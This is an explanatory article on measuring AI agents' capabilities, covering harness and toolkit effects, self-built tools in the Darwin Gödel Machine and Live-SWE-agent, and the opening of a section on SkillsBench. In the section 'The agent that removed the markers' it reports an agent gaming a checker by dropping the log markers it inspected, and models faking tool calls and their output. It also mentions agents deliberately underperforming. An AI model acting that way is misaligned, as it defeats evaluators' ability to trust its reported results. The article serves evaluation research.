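# Letting an AI agent build its own tools during a capability evaluation

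## What a capability evaluation measures and why the toolkit matters

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. Developers, government institutes and independent testers run these tests to decide, among other things, whether a model is safe to release and what safeguards it needs. In many of them, the model works as an agent, running programs, reading files and searching the web over many steps instead of answering a single question. The score then depends on both the model and the software around it. Evaluators usually write that software themselves, but they could let the model being tested write some of it. Whether they should depends on what they take the score to mean.

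### One task and its parts

In an invented example, an agent must find the month of 1987 in which a certain river gauge showed its highest reading. The answer is in a table on a regional water archive's website, and the table appears only after a script on the page has run. The grader checks only the name of the month.

The *model* is the trained network that reads and produces text. By itself it cannot open a web page. A *tool* is code or an interface that the model can call to act or to get information. Here the agent has a command line and a browser that returns pages as plain text. A *skill* is a stored package of instructions, sometimes with code, for doing a kind of task. An example is a page of advice on reading hydrological tables, with a warning that archives often write −999 for a missing value. The *toolkit* is all the tools and skills available during a task. The *harness* is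 the whole program around the model: the prompts, the toolkit, the memory, and the control loop that passes the model's requests to the tools and returns the results. Much of the literature calls it a "scaffold". Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who analysed public leaderboard data on agents, also include calls to other models, voting among several answers, and rules for trimming old text from the model's limited context.

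*Elicitation* means getting a model to show what it can do, through prompts, tools, extra computation or training. If the text browser doesn't run the archive's script, the model receives an empty page, answers that the data are unavailable, and scores zero. With a browser that runs scripts, the same model reads off the month and scores above zero.

Real cases have been nearly as stark. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, recall that GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows (a type of memory bug) in the security benchmark CyberSecEval 2. With a new harness from the Naptime project, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it could try several times. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy,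 credit the improvement to tool use and written-out reasoning, among other techniques. The rise from 71% to 100% came from repeated attempts with the same harness, so it reflects pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, rather than better tools.

### Why every score is a lower bound

Fix a model, a population of tasks and a budget *B*, which might be a number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), a sum of money or a stretch of time. For any toolkit *T*, let *V*(*T*) be the expected score when the model works with *T*, averaged over the tasks and over the randomness in the model's output. The *capability ceiling* is then

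*C*(*B*) = max *V*(*T*), over all toolkits *T* that fit within *B*.

*C*(*B*) is a maximum over a set of toolkits, so *V*(*T*₀) ≤ *C*(*B*) for any toolkit *T*₀ an evaluator picks from that set, whoever wrote it. The difference *C*(*B*) − *V*(*T*₀) is the *elicitation gap*. If a self-built toolkit *T*₁ scores higher than a human-built *T*₀, the gap under *T*₀ was at least *V*(*T*₁) − *V*(*T*₀), but the evaluator still doesn't know how far *C*(*B*) lies above *V*(*T*₁). If *T*₁ scores lower, the evaluator has lost only the money spent on the experiment. In either case, the evaluator can report the higher score.

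That last step needs some care because evaluators can't observe *V*(*T*) directly. They have only an average over a finite set of tasks, which luck can push above the true value, and the highest of several noisy averages tends to be a lucky one. Evaluators can avoid this problem by choosing the toolkit on *development tasks* and measuring the final score on *held-out tasks* that played no part in the choice. Tuning and measuring on the same items is among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of national AI institutes. As a rule of thumb, the guide suggests two to five items for first exploration, 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the reported result. The guide mainly covers tests simpler than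 agentic ones, but the rule applies to agentic tests too.

The set of permitted toolkits also needs a limit. "All toolkits" would include a lookup table of every answer and a solution already programmed by an expert, so the ceiling would measure the expert's ability instead of the model's. The set should therefore contain only toolkits that a builder could produce without seeing the held-out tasks. Having the model build its own tools partly addresses this problem. If the model wrote a solver after seeing only development tasks, it deserves credit for that solver, whereas a clever human-built tool always leaves some doubt about whose ability the score reflects. An evaluator also has to state whether the budget *B* covers building the toolkit or only using it.

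*More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), recommends plotting the score against the token budget and treating any score from a curve that is still rising as a lower bound. Even a flat curve may not show the agent's ceiling, because it is flat for one toolkit. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a model may gain little from more computation because computation does not help, or because the evaluation protocol imposed the limit. The agent at the water archive, for example, would get the same empty page after fifty million tokens as after five. The toolkit can also determine whether a large budget is usable at all. For the 50-million-token runs in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the institute added a tool that compresses the agent's history so that it fits in the context. In those runs, agents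 solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens.

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations in general cannot establish upper bounds on capability, because failing to elicit a capability is weak evidence that it is absent. The same conclusion follows from the definition of the ceiling. Evaluators can still raise the lower bound, and in practice they have to decide which failures to try to remove.

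### METR's three kinds of failure

In March 2024 METR, a research organisation that tests how well models work autonomously, published guidelines on drawing out a model's full capabilities during an evaluation. The guidelines are now out of date, but their classification of failures is still the clearest explanation of why evaluators find it hard to get tools right.

METR wanted a score that reflects what a model could do after a plausible amount of further improvement, without requiring the evaluator to make all of that improvement. The evaluator starts with basic fine-tuning and the best available harness, which must at least let the model reason in writing, use a command line and work on tasks too long for its context. The evaluator runs the development tasks, sorts the failures by cause and tries to fix them, then runs the test set. How the evaluator treats a failure on the test set depends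 on its type.

*Spurious* failures have little to do with capability, and one small fix removes them on nearly all tasks. For example, a bug in the harness may cut off the end of the river question, or the model may refuse a harmless request or submit an answer without checking it, even though most of its budget remains. Evaluators should correct these failures even in the final test, either by fixing the problem and rerunning the task or by counting the run as a success.

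*Real* failures have no obvious fix. For example, the model may reason wrongly about a tricky technical concept or lose track of information from earlier in the task. METR asks for a good-faith effort to fix these failures on the development tasks, after which any that occur on the test set count.

*Tradeoffs* are failures that are easy to correct on any one task but may not be correctable on all tasks together. Some come from the agent's disposition. An agent that checks every step carefully runs out of tokens on long tasks, but checking less causes errors on other tasks. Other tradeoffs come from tools, such as a browser that misreads certain websites, each of which needs its own extra logic. More generally, a simple addition to the toolkit would prevent failure on a particular task, but nobody can build one for every possible task. The water archive is an example. METR lets evaluators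 either patch tradeoffs at test time, as if they were spurious, or fix the most important ones on the development tasks and count the rest as real.

If an evaluator patches the toolkit at test time, the score partly reflects the evaluator's own ability, because the evaluator has studied the test task, diagnosed the problem and written the fix. But leaving the failure in place means recording an inability that a few lines of code would have removed, and someone who wanted to misuse the model on that website would write them.

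The strongest argument for letting the model build its own tools is that it can do so during each task. The tool-related tradeoffs are intractable because they require human labour in advance, when the evaluator is not supposed to know the test tasks. A model that receives the empty page can write twenty lines of code to fetch the archive's data directly. The evaluator has not intervened, so there is no dispute about who solved the problem. The argument even applies to some real failures, since the causes METR lists for them include toolkits whose ideal version would take a lot of human labour to create or identify.

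In its guidelines, METR recommends that evaluators state that another team would probably not improve much on their result, and suggests testing this by having another team try. Letting the agent build its own tools would also give evaluators a cheap way to run that test. A model with a budget for building tools can serve as the second team, though not a very independent one if it has the same blind spots when building tools as when doing the tasks.

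Models do not necessarily build the tools they lack. The agent has to recognise that a missing tool is the problem, write one that works and have enough budget left to use it. It also has to be trying to do well, not underperforming on purpose. The guidelines' list of failures gives some reason to doubt that agents will manage this, since it includes agents that navigate the web with a few familiar commands even when the harness offers a proper browser. However, any harness with a command line already lets the model write scripts, so a "human-built" condition is seldom free of self-built tools. Experiments on self-building therefore mostly measure the gain when the harness also prompts the model to build tools, saves them and reserves a budget for making them.

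METR based the guidelines on experience rather than experiments, and called them "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". It had not run a full evaluation using them or checked that the three types behave as distinct clusters. Its later practice looks simpler. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, last updated in May 2026, describes how staff choose a harness on a small development set, fix spurious failures there, and then launch six runs per task on a larger test set, about a thousand runs in all. It does not mention treating tradeoffs separately.

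### How much elicitation is enough

For dangerous capabilities, Shah and colleagues define elicitation as finding the score that the model could reach with about as much enhancement as a motivated bad actor would carry out. They concede that there is "no clear boundary" on how much to do, because some further improvement is always possible. They add that trying to outdo any likely attacker would probably waste effort that could go to other safety work, and they leave the right amount as an open question. An earlier version of the company's policy, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, referred only to "appropriate scaffolding and other augmentations".

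AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* similarly relates elicitation to the skills, expertise and computing resources of different malicious actors, and gives its researchers a checklist that covers baselines, pilot studies, fixing egregious failures and using external tools properly. More recently, AISI has looked in the data for rules on when to stop adding computation. One is a "minimum informative budget", the point at which more computation no longer lets the agent solve harder tasks. Another, from the security company Irregular, AISI's partner in studying cyber tasks, divides the cost of all attempts by the number of successes. The budget at which this figure is lowest is a sensible place to stop. The figure is high at tiny budgets because almost nothing succeeds, falls as the budget grows, and rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong hopeless runs.

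Both rules concern how long the agent may run, and neither helps an evaluator decide when to stop improving its tools. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, from AISI researchers, notes that a pass rate alone doesn't show how much each further unit of engineering would add. Letting the agent build its own tools could help because its building effort can be measured in tokens. Human tool-building takes irregular amounts of staff time, which few evaluators record, let alone vary. With an agent, an evaluator can double the token budget for building and see whether the score on held-out tasks changes.

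The argument about what a bad actor would do also applies only to misuse. Barnett and Thiergart note that for misuse an evaluator need only consider what humans can get out of a system, while under-elicitation is much more worrying for risks from autonomous systems. An agent that runs unattended with a command line can write its own tools, so those tools are part of the capability being evaluated, whether or not an attacker would have bothered to write them.

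### Three forms of self-building

A model can build tools at different moments, and the scores that result do not mean the same thing.

An agent can write *in-task tools*, which exist only while it works on one scored task. The agent at the water archive writes its parser and finds the month, and the next task starts with the original toolkit. Because nothing carries over, answers can't leak between tasks that way. Every token used to build a tool counts against that task's budget. This accounting is accurate but strict, because a tool that uses half the budget has to make up for it within the same task.

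A *frozen toolkit* is built in a separate phase. The model writes and revises tools or skills while working on development tasks, and the evaluator locks the result before the held-out tasks begin. This is the ordinary development-and-test procedure with the model doing the engineer's job. People can inspect the tools before the measurement, and the effort of building them is spread over every later task. However, the model has to anticipate what those tasks will require. A parser for the water archive is useless if the held-out questions concern court records, and METR's warning sign for overfitting, a development score well above the test score, applies to a model's tools as much as to an engineer's. A model that writes skills for itself before it starts work has to anticipate its needs in the same way.

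With a *growing library*, the agent carries tools from each scored task to the next. This is realistic, since a long-running deployed agent might well work this way, but it is the hardest of the three arrangements to interpret. The agent has a richer toolkit on the fiftieth task than on the first, so the average score depends on the order and number of tasks and isn't *V*(*T*) for any single toolkit *T*. Outcomes on different tasks also stop being independent, so error bars that assume independence can be too narrow. If the agent learns which of its answers were right, the held-out tasks become development tasks. Evaluators can run the tasks in several random orders, which requires more runs, and withhold the grades, which weakens the library.

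### The human-built yardstick

A self-built toolkit has to beat something, and the evidence on how much human-built harnesses differ from each other seems at first to conflict.

In February 2026 METR tested whether its plain harnesses were holding models back. It mostly uses ReAct, a loop in which the model acts, reads the result and acts again, and Triframe, which adds an advisor before each step, several proposed actions and a vote among them. METR compared these with Claude Code and Codex, the coding products of Anthropic and OpenAI, which have more elaborate prompts and are optimised for their makers' own models. It measured each agent's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of human expert work, at which the agent succeeds half the time. To see how far the results depended on chance, METR compared the harnesses over many bootstrap samples, which are random redraws of the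 data. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, so the two were about even. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so if anything it did worse, though the difference was not statistically significant.

A shortage of tokens does not seem to explain the result, since quadrupling Claude Code's token budget barely changed its horizon. The setup may have contributed, since METR describes its adaptations of the two products as rough and ran Codex with GPT-5 rather than the GPT-5 variant made for Codex. METR also found the outcome unsurprising, because people mostly use these products interactively and check the work as it goes. In the automated runs, GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering further help, although there was no user to respond.

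Four months later, *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reported that the choice of harness changed one model's accuracy by as much as 28 percentage points. GAIA is a set of questions for general assistants that require web browsing, file reading and reasoning over several steps, much like the river question. Starace registered the plan in advance and ran five models on 53 easier (Level 1) and 86 harder (Level 2) questions, three attempts each, with three harnesses. One harness was a standard ReAct loop, another split the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third had the model write a full plan and then carry it out under a fresh prompt. The table gives accuracy on the harder questions, leaving out runs that a software fault at one provider interrupted.

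| Model | ReAct (own tool set) | Planner, actor, rater (shared tool set) | Planner, then executor (shared tool set) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 84% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 74% | 71% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 51% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% |

The 28-point gap for Opus, between 56% and 84%, needs two corrections. The first is for the interrupted runs, which it excludes. If they count as failures, the gap shrinks to 14 points. The fault that interrupted them occurred after the harness had trimmed earlier web addresses from the agent's context. This trimming happens in long runs, which probably involve harder questions, so excluding the interrupted runs may inflate the two structured harnesses' scores. The true gap plausibly lies between 14 and 28 points.

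The second, which matters more for anyone interested in toolkits, is that the harnesses had different tools. All three could run shell commands and Python, but the ReAct agent had an interactive web browser, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor instead. Starace acknowledges that comparisons with ReAct mix the effect of the loop with the effect of the tools. Only the two right-hand columns compare loops alone, and there the gap for Opus, the strongest Anthropic model in the study, falls to about one point, which is indistinguishable from zero. Almost the whole difference for Opus appeared at the step where the tools changed. One would expect this if the tools caused most of the difference, but the loop changed at the same step, so the data cannot prove it. The loop did matter for some models. With identical tools, having the full plan in advance raised Gemini's score by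 11 points and lowered Haiku's by 26.

These results are compatible with METR's. METR compared harnesses that were all reasonably good. Its preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 4.5 does better with ReAct than with Triframe, and that GPT-5 does better with Triframe, so each commercial product was compared with the stronger of the two plain options. Switching between harnesses may change little when both are among the best human designs. Starace reports the gap between the best and worst of three harnesses, which can never be negative and which a single harness poorly suited to the model can make large. The tasks also differ, since a command line covers most of what a software task requires, while answering a question about an obscure web page can depend entirely on the browser. METR found no significant difference, but time horizons are imprecise, so a moderate difference could still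 exist.

Gundlach and colleagues found the same mixture in leaderboard data for 18 models. Switching from a general harness to a specialised one helped some models and hurt others, and in the best cases cut the cost of a given accuracy about a hundredfold. They warn that the specialised harnesses may be overfitted to their benchmarks. To estimate a model's maximum capability, they advise running it with several harnesses and taking the best result. They briefly raise the possibility that future models will design their own tools as needed, but think it more likely that harnesses will stay important.

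Their advice sets the standard for judging self-building. A self-built toolkit that beats an untuned default by 15 points may only have replaced a bad browser, which an engineer could have done in an afternoon. To show that self-building brings the score closer to the ceiling than human work does, an experiment has to give the agent and the human engineers the same starting tools, then compare the agent's result with that of the best human-built harness for that model, chosen on development tasks.

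## Coding agents that write their own tools: the Darwin Gödel Machine and Live-SWE-agent

Voyager, a Minecraft agent from 2023, saved the programs it wrote as skills and combined them in later tasks. The same year, *Large Language Models as Tool Makers* (LATM) had a strong model write reusable Python functions for a cheaper model to call.

Coding agents were a natural next step because their harnesses are programs, and they are built to edit programs. Two projects from 2025 had them build their own tools in different ways. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites an agent over two weeks of trial and error and then stops changing it, which produces a frozen toolkit. Live-SWE-agent writes in-task tools and discards them when the task ends. Both report results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. The agent gets the project's code from before the fix and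 must change it to resolve the issue. Hidden tests from the original fix determine whether it succeeded.

### Evolving an agent by trial and error

A Gödel machine is a theoretical program, proposed by Jürgen Schmidhuber, that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Nobody can supply such proofs in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) replaces them with benchmark tests. It also borrows from evolution the idea of keeping many variants. The system changes only the code around the underlying model, not the model's weights.

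The run starts with an archive of one agent, which has a command line and a crude editor that can display or overwrite only whole files. It then produces one new agent in each of 80 rounds.

To choose a parent, the program gives every agent in the archive with a less than perfect score the weight

*w* = *s* × *h*, where *s* = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*α* − 0.5))) and *h* = 1 / (1 + *n*).

Here *α* is the share of benchmark tasks that the agent solves, and *n* is the number of its children that can still edit code. The agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. An agent that solves 50% of tasks has *s* = 0.5, while one that solves 20% has *s* ≈ 0.05, so if neither has children, the better agent is about ten times as likely to become a parent. Once the better agent has nine working children and the other still has none, they are about equally likely to be selected.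 Weak agents always have some chance of selection, because a poor version may contain an idea that proves useful later.

A separate model, OpenAI's o1, then reads the parent's code, the log of a task the parent failed, and the hidden tests and their results. It proposes one general improvement, written as a feature request. The parent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, implements the request in its own code, and the edited version is the child.

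Each child attempts ten benchmark tasks. The program discards children that can no longer edit code, which was about half of them in the SWE-bench run. The rest attempt 50 more tasks and enter the archive with their scores. The strongest then attempt a set of 200 tasks.

The agent has outside help in building its own tools. o1 decides what to build, and people wrote the instructions telling it to prefer tools that work on any project. Zhang and colleagues also ran the method on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. In that run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet built the tools and o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, used them.

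### The gains and how far they carry over

On SWE-bench Verified, the best agent scored 50.0%, up from 20.0% for the starting agent. On Polyglot, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The starting agent scored about the same on both sets, so the 50 tasks were probably not much easier. The best agent's lower score on the full benchmark is what one would expect if the search had selected it partly because it was lucky on those 50 tasks or particularly suited to them. There is no similar check on the SWE-bench score, which comes from tasks that were also used to rank the agents.

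An evaluator would normally keep the hidden tests away from a builder. Zhang and colleagues read the logs and edits and found no hard-coded answers. In their survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) ask for a further check that compares updated and frozen agents on held-out tasks under matched conditions. The closest the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments come to this is testing agents evolved on one benchmark on another. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as much as the agent evolved on Polyglot. The agent evolved on Polyglot brought only a small gain on SWE-bench, from 20.0% to 24.5%.

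Zhang and colleagues tested which parts of the method mattered by removing them one at a time. Without the archive, every new agent had to build on the latest working one, and the SWE-bench score reached only 23.0% because a bad edit made later improvements harder. The score reached 39.7% when the method always chose the best agent as the parent, and 39.0% when the original agent made all the edits.

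The 39.0% is the most interesting of these numbers for evaluators because it shows that a builder that never improved still produced 19 of the 30 points gained. Most of the gain therefore came from trying many edits and keeping what worked. The rest came from better agents writing better tools, if the difference is real. Zhang and colleagues report repeated runs only for the full method on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% on the small task set with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The 11-point gap on SWE-bench is therefore probably not just luck, but its size is uncertain.

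The toolkit from the SWE-bench run also helped other models. It raised o3-mini from 23.0% to 33.0% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 19.0% to 59.5%. The toolkit from the Polyglot run, which the search had fitted to o3-mini, barely helped the Claude models, raising 3.5 Sonnet from 32.0% to 33.3% and 3.7 Sonnet from 35.6% to 36.8%. Before its 40-point gain on SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had done no better than its predecessor in the starting harness, which would make sense if the harness, not the model, was limiting its score.

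### Tools that people had already built

The winning SWE-bench agent differs from its ancestor by only a few changes. Its editor can show a chosen range of lines. It changes a file by replacing one string with another, and the edit fails unless the old string occurs exactly once. When the conversation outgrows the model's context, the harness summarises the older messages. The harness also rejects any patch that is empty or touches only test files. It collects up to three candidate patches, runs the project's existing tests on each and submits the best, using another model call to break ties.

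Anthropic had already built an editor like this one. In January 2025 it described a harness for the same Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a command line and an editor that replaces a string only if it occurs exactly once. Its engineers had tried several ways of specifying edits and found this one the most reliable. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Text editor tool* describes the same option for viewing a range of lines, and the two editors share the parameter names `old_str`, `new_str` and `view_range`. On Polyglot, the search later added text insertion and undo, which Anthropic's editor also had. Claude may have learned the design in training, and the experiment cannot show whether it recalled the design or invented it.

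Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 49% of the 500 tasks with Anthropic's harness. OpenHands, using the same model, solved 51.0% of the 200 tasks on which Zhang and colleagues tested their best agents. It was then the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's maintainers had reproduced. The standard error on 200 tasks is about 3.5 points, so these two scores and the evolved agent's 50.0% are indistinguishable.

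The search brought an agent with a poor editor up to the level of good human engineering and stopped there. Zhang and colleagues kept the starting agent simple on purpose so that any improvement would be easy to see, which is reasonable in a demonstration of self-improvement. But as a result, the 30-point gain mostly reflects how weak the starting agent was, and some of it may come from the extra attempts at each task. It is not an estimate of how much self-building adds to a decent harness.

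The Polyglot results look more favorable to the method. The evolved agent clearly beat Aider, a coding agent whose developers had been testing it on that benchmark for more than a year. However, the comparison used the same small set of tasks that the search had used to select the evolved agent.

### The agent that removed the markers

Zhang and colleagues also ran the search with a different goal, which was to reduce fake tool calls. When its context grew very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a made-up command and its output, such as a list of passing tests, without running anything. To detect this, the researchers had the harness put special markers around each real tool call in its log. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. On each of three tasks, an agent could earn one point for avoiding fake calls and another for using real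 tools throughout, and its score was the average across the tasks. The researchers hid the checking code from the agents and told them to leave the markers alone.

One agent reached 1.67 legitimately, after its ancestors had improved the logging and tried remedies such as deleting fake calls from the model's output. Another got a perfect 2.0 after only two edits. It had stopped writing the markers that the checker looked for in the log, which left the problem of fake calls unsolved. The edit broke an explicit instruction, but it may not have been a deliberate cheat, since a code comment describes it as a move to a tidier log format. A search that keeps whatever scores well will keep such an edit whatever its intent.

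Zhang and colleagues found that this kind of gaming was more common when the checking code was visible, but hiding the code did not eliminate it. The checker was vulnerable because it relied on a log produced by the agent's own code. An evaluator who lets a model build its own tools has to prevent it from accessing the grader and everything the grader reads. It also helps to read what the model has built, especially when the score is perfect. The problem persists with stronger models. METR reported in August 2026 that agents in an OpenAI evaluation the month before had targeted the scoring instead of the tasks.

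### Writing tools in the middle of a task

Live-SWE-agent builds tools while it works on a task, with no separate building phase. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIVE-SWE-AGENT*, started from mini-SWE-agent, a harness of about 100 lines whose only tool is a command line, and changed little except its prompts. In the opening prompt, they tell the model that it can write its own tools as Python scripts. The scripts should give informative output and error messages, but they need not be useful beyond the current task. After each command, the harness adds a request to review the work so far and decide whether a new tool would help. They also warn the model not to avoid making tools just because it can manage with basic commands. They kept the same control loop and the same limits of 250 steps and $3 per issue.

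One issue came from Open Library, a project that catalogues books, and involved MARC, a file format for library records. Some of the project's test records are binary files, which are hard to read from a command line. The agent wrote a script, `marc_analyzer.py`, that loads a record with the project's own parser and passes it to the project's function for turning records into book entries. The script then prints the extracted data, including the book's languages, or "NOT FOUND" if there are none. This let the agent use one command to see the data the project's code extracted from a record, both before and after changing the code.

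The script is a real counterpart to the parser for the water archive, because nobody could have known it was needed before reading the issue.

Many of the other tools are ordinary editors, file viewers and search scripts, but these can still be useful. A self-written editor warns the model when the text it wants to replace isn't in the file, whereas `sed`, the standard command for such edits, reports success and changes nothing. However, the prompt includes an instruction to create at least a simple edit tool, so the "self-built" toolkit partly reflects a human judgement about what was missing.

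### Scores with and without tool creation

Both agents can write scripts, so comparing them isolates the effect of the prompts. Xia and colleagues report these results on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with one attempt per task and the average cost in brackets:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Live-SWE-agent | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 59.8% ($0.04) | 63.0% ($0.05) | 3.2 points |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% ($0.28) | 68.4% ($0.27) | 3.4 points |
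| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.6% ($0.56) | 75.4% ($0.68) | 4.8 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% ($0.46) | 77.4% ($0.48) | 3.2 points |

Treating the two runs for each model as independent gives a standard error of about three points for the difference, so no single row is strong evidence. Four gains of similar size are better evidence, and a small real effect seems likely. In November 2025, 77.4% was also the highest single-attempt score that Xia and colleagues could find for any agent, including commercial ones.

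In a smaller test on 50 of the tasks, tool creation did not help some models. GPT-5-Nano, the weakest, fell from 44% to 14%. It showed no understanding of what the tools were for and often got stuck in a loop. GPT-5-Mini went from 60% to 58%, a difference of one task. Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 58% to 64%, GPT-5 from 60% to 68% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 62% to 76%.

Xia and colleagues conclude that stronger models benefit more. The collapse of GPT-5-Nano supports the idea that a model needs some minimum ability to benefit, but the full benchmark shows no such trend above that level. GPT-5-Mini and Gemini 3 Pro, the weakest and strongest models in the table, both gained 3.2 points, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's gain shrank from 14 points on the 50-task subset to 4.8. The only evidence that the reminder after each step matters comes from the same 50 tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 64% with the opening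 prompt alone and 76% with the reminders, although the average number of tools per task rose only from 2.9 to 3.3. The difference in score is six tasks out of 50, which could easily shrink to two or three per 50 in a larger sample.

Other researchers have since compared the two agents and found a smaller benefit from tool creation. *SWE-Replay* (2026), a study of repeated sampling, ran both with several attempts per task. In its baseline results, Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.4% without tool creation and 75.6% with it, while Devstral-Small-2, a small open-weight model, scored 62.2% and 63.2%. For Claude Opus 4.5, *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (Score)*, a page on the benchmark-results site Wizwand, listed 76.2% for mini-SWE-agent and 74.6% for Live-SWE-agent in April 2026. So tool creation did not help the strongest Claude model in these comparisons and may have slightly lowered its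 score.

*Learning from Repair Experience* (2026) reuses the tool-making prompt to fix security vulnerabilities. It concludes that making tools mainly saves effort, while keeping experience from earlier repairs does more to raise the best performance an agent can reach. If that holds elsewhere, tool creation matters most to an evaluator when the budget is tight.

### Against the best human-built harnesses

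SWE-Bench Pro is a harder benchmark, with 731 public tasks in four programming languages. Xia and colleagues used it to compare Live-SWE-agent with SWE-agent, a human-built harness of nearly 7,000 lines with its own viewing and editing tools. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in both, Live-SWE-agent solved 45.8% of the tasks and SWE-agent solved 43.6%. The gap is smaller than its standard error of about 2.6 points. Even a tie would be a respectable result, because Live-SWE-agent used a few paragraphs of prompt in place of thousands of lines of code.

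The score for the human-built harness came from the benchmark's makers, and later runs have produced different scores. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Pro 1.0 (test)* lists runs from February 2026 in which the same model scored 50.5% with SWE-agent and 43.0% with mini-SWE-agent. Live-SWE-agent's 45.8% is about three points above mini-SWE-agent, which provides only a command line, and almost five below SWE-agent, the human-built harness. These gaps are rough because settings differ between teams.

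Results on SWE-bench Verified are similar. According to Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 76.0% with SWE-agent, 74.6% with OpenHands and 68.4% with mini-SWE-agent. Live-SWE-agent's 75.4% falls between the scores of the two larger human-built harnesses. For this model, prompting it to build tools closed most of the gap between a bare command line and the best human-built harness, and there is no sign that it did more than that.

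With Claude Opus 4.5, the same three harnesses scored between 77.8% and 79%, so there was hardly anything to recover. In the April comparison, the system from *AgentSPEX* (2026), which provides a language for writing out an agent's workflow, scored highest at 77.1%, less than a point above the bare command line. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, concludes that in general most of the machinery in commercial harnesses is overhead if only benchmark scores matter. Self-building therefore has little left to add on ordinary software tasks with a strong model, because the gap it could close has become very small.

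### What each method costs

One run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, probably mostly for testing. Zhang and colleagues put a 60-task evaluation at $350, so the forty or so agents that got past the first ten tasks would account for roughly $14,000. On Polyglot, 60 tasks with o3-mini cost about $5. The evolved agents cost more to run than the original.

Live-SWE-agent has no upfront cost. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, tool creation added 12 cents per task, or $60 over the whole of SWE-bench Verified. At that rate, an evaluator could run more than 180,000 tasks before the extra spending matched the cost of one Darwin Gödel Machine run. With GPT-5, tool creation saved one cent per task.

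The cheaper method, Live-SWE-agent, also scored higher. On a 60-task subset of SWE-bench Verified, Xia and colleagues report 65.0% for Live-SWE-agent, 53.3% for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 56.7% for the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a later system of the same kind. They took the other two scores from earlier work, and the lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine is seven tasks. One drawback of Live-SWE-agent is that it has to write a new editor for every issue. Xia and colleagues suggest saving useful tools as skills for later tasks.

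### Where the benchmarks stand now

All of these scores are well below the current best. As of June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos had the top score on SWE-bench Verified, 93.9%, according to the leaderboard site Steel.dev. With about six points left to gain, the benchmark can no longer show much difference between toolkits.

Morph, a company that sells tools for coding agents, reports that a collection of SWE-Bench Pro results for 57 models includes a score of 65.7% for a preview of the model Hy4. Morph found no entry for Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra, so the listed scores may understate what current models can do. Scale AI, which made the benchmark, runs every model under standard conditions for its own leaderboard. In the August 2026 guide *SWE-bench Pro*, Hanks notes that OpenAI has audited the public tasks and no longer recommends the benchmark. Hanks attributes part of the rise in scores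 to causes other than better models.

GPT-5's results show how much such causes can change a score. When SWE-Bench Pro launched, Scale Labs reported 23.3% for GPT-5 with SWE-agent. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard later listed it at 36.3% with the same harness, using high reasoning effort, no cost cap and a 250-turn limit. That 13-point difference is several times the gain from tool creation for any model on the full benchmarks. Epoch AI reports on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that scores rose significantly in February 2026, when it upgraded its harness, test environments and token limits together.

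Morph notes that the top three public results on Scale AI's standard leaderboard come from mini-SWE-agent, the bare command-line agent from which Live-SWE-agent started. These entries don't use elaborate toolkits of either kind.

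## Skills written by the model against skills written by people: SkillsBench

A strong model gains little from better tools on ordinary software tasks, partly because it already knows how to do the work. Toolkits should matter more where success depends on specialist procedures, such as how hydrologists estimate flood risk. People usually package such knowledge as skills. If a model could write equally good skills, an evaluator would not need a specialist for every field tested.

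*SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built to compare skills written by the model with skills written by people. Its latest version has 87 tasks in eight domains, chosen from 400 submissions. Each task comes with an instruction written by a person, an isolated computing environment with data files, a reference solution, and a script that checks the agent's output. The agent passes only if every check succeeds, and no model is used in grading.

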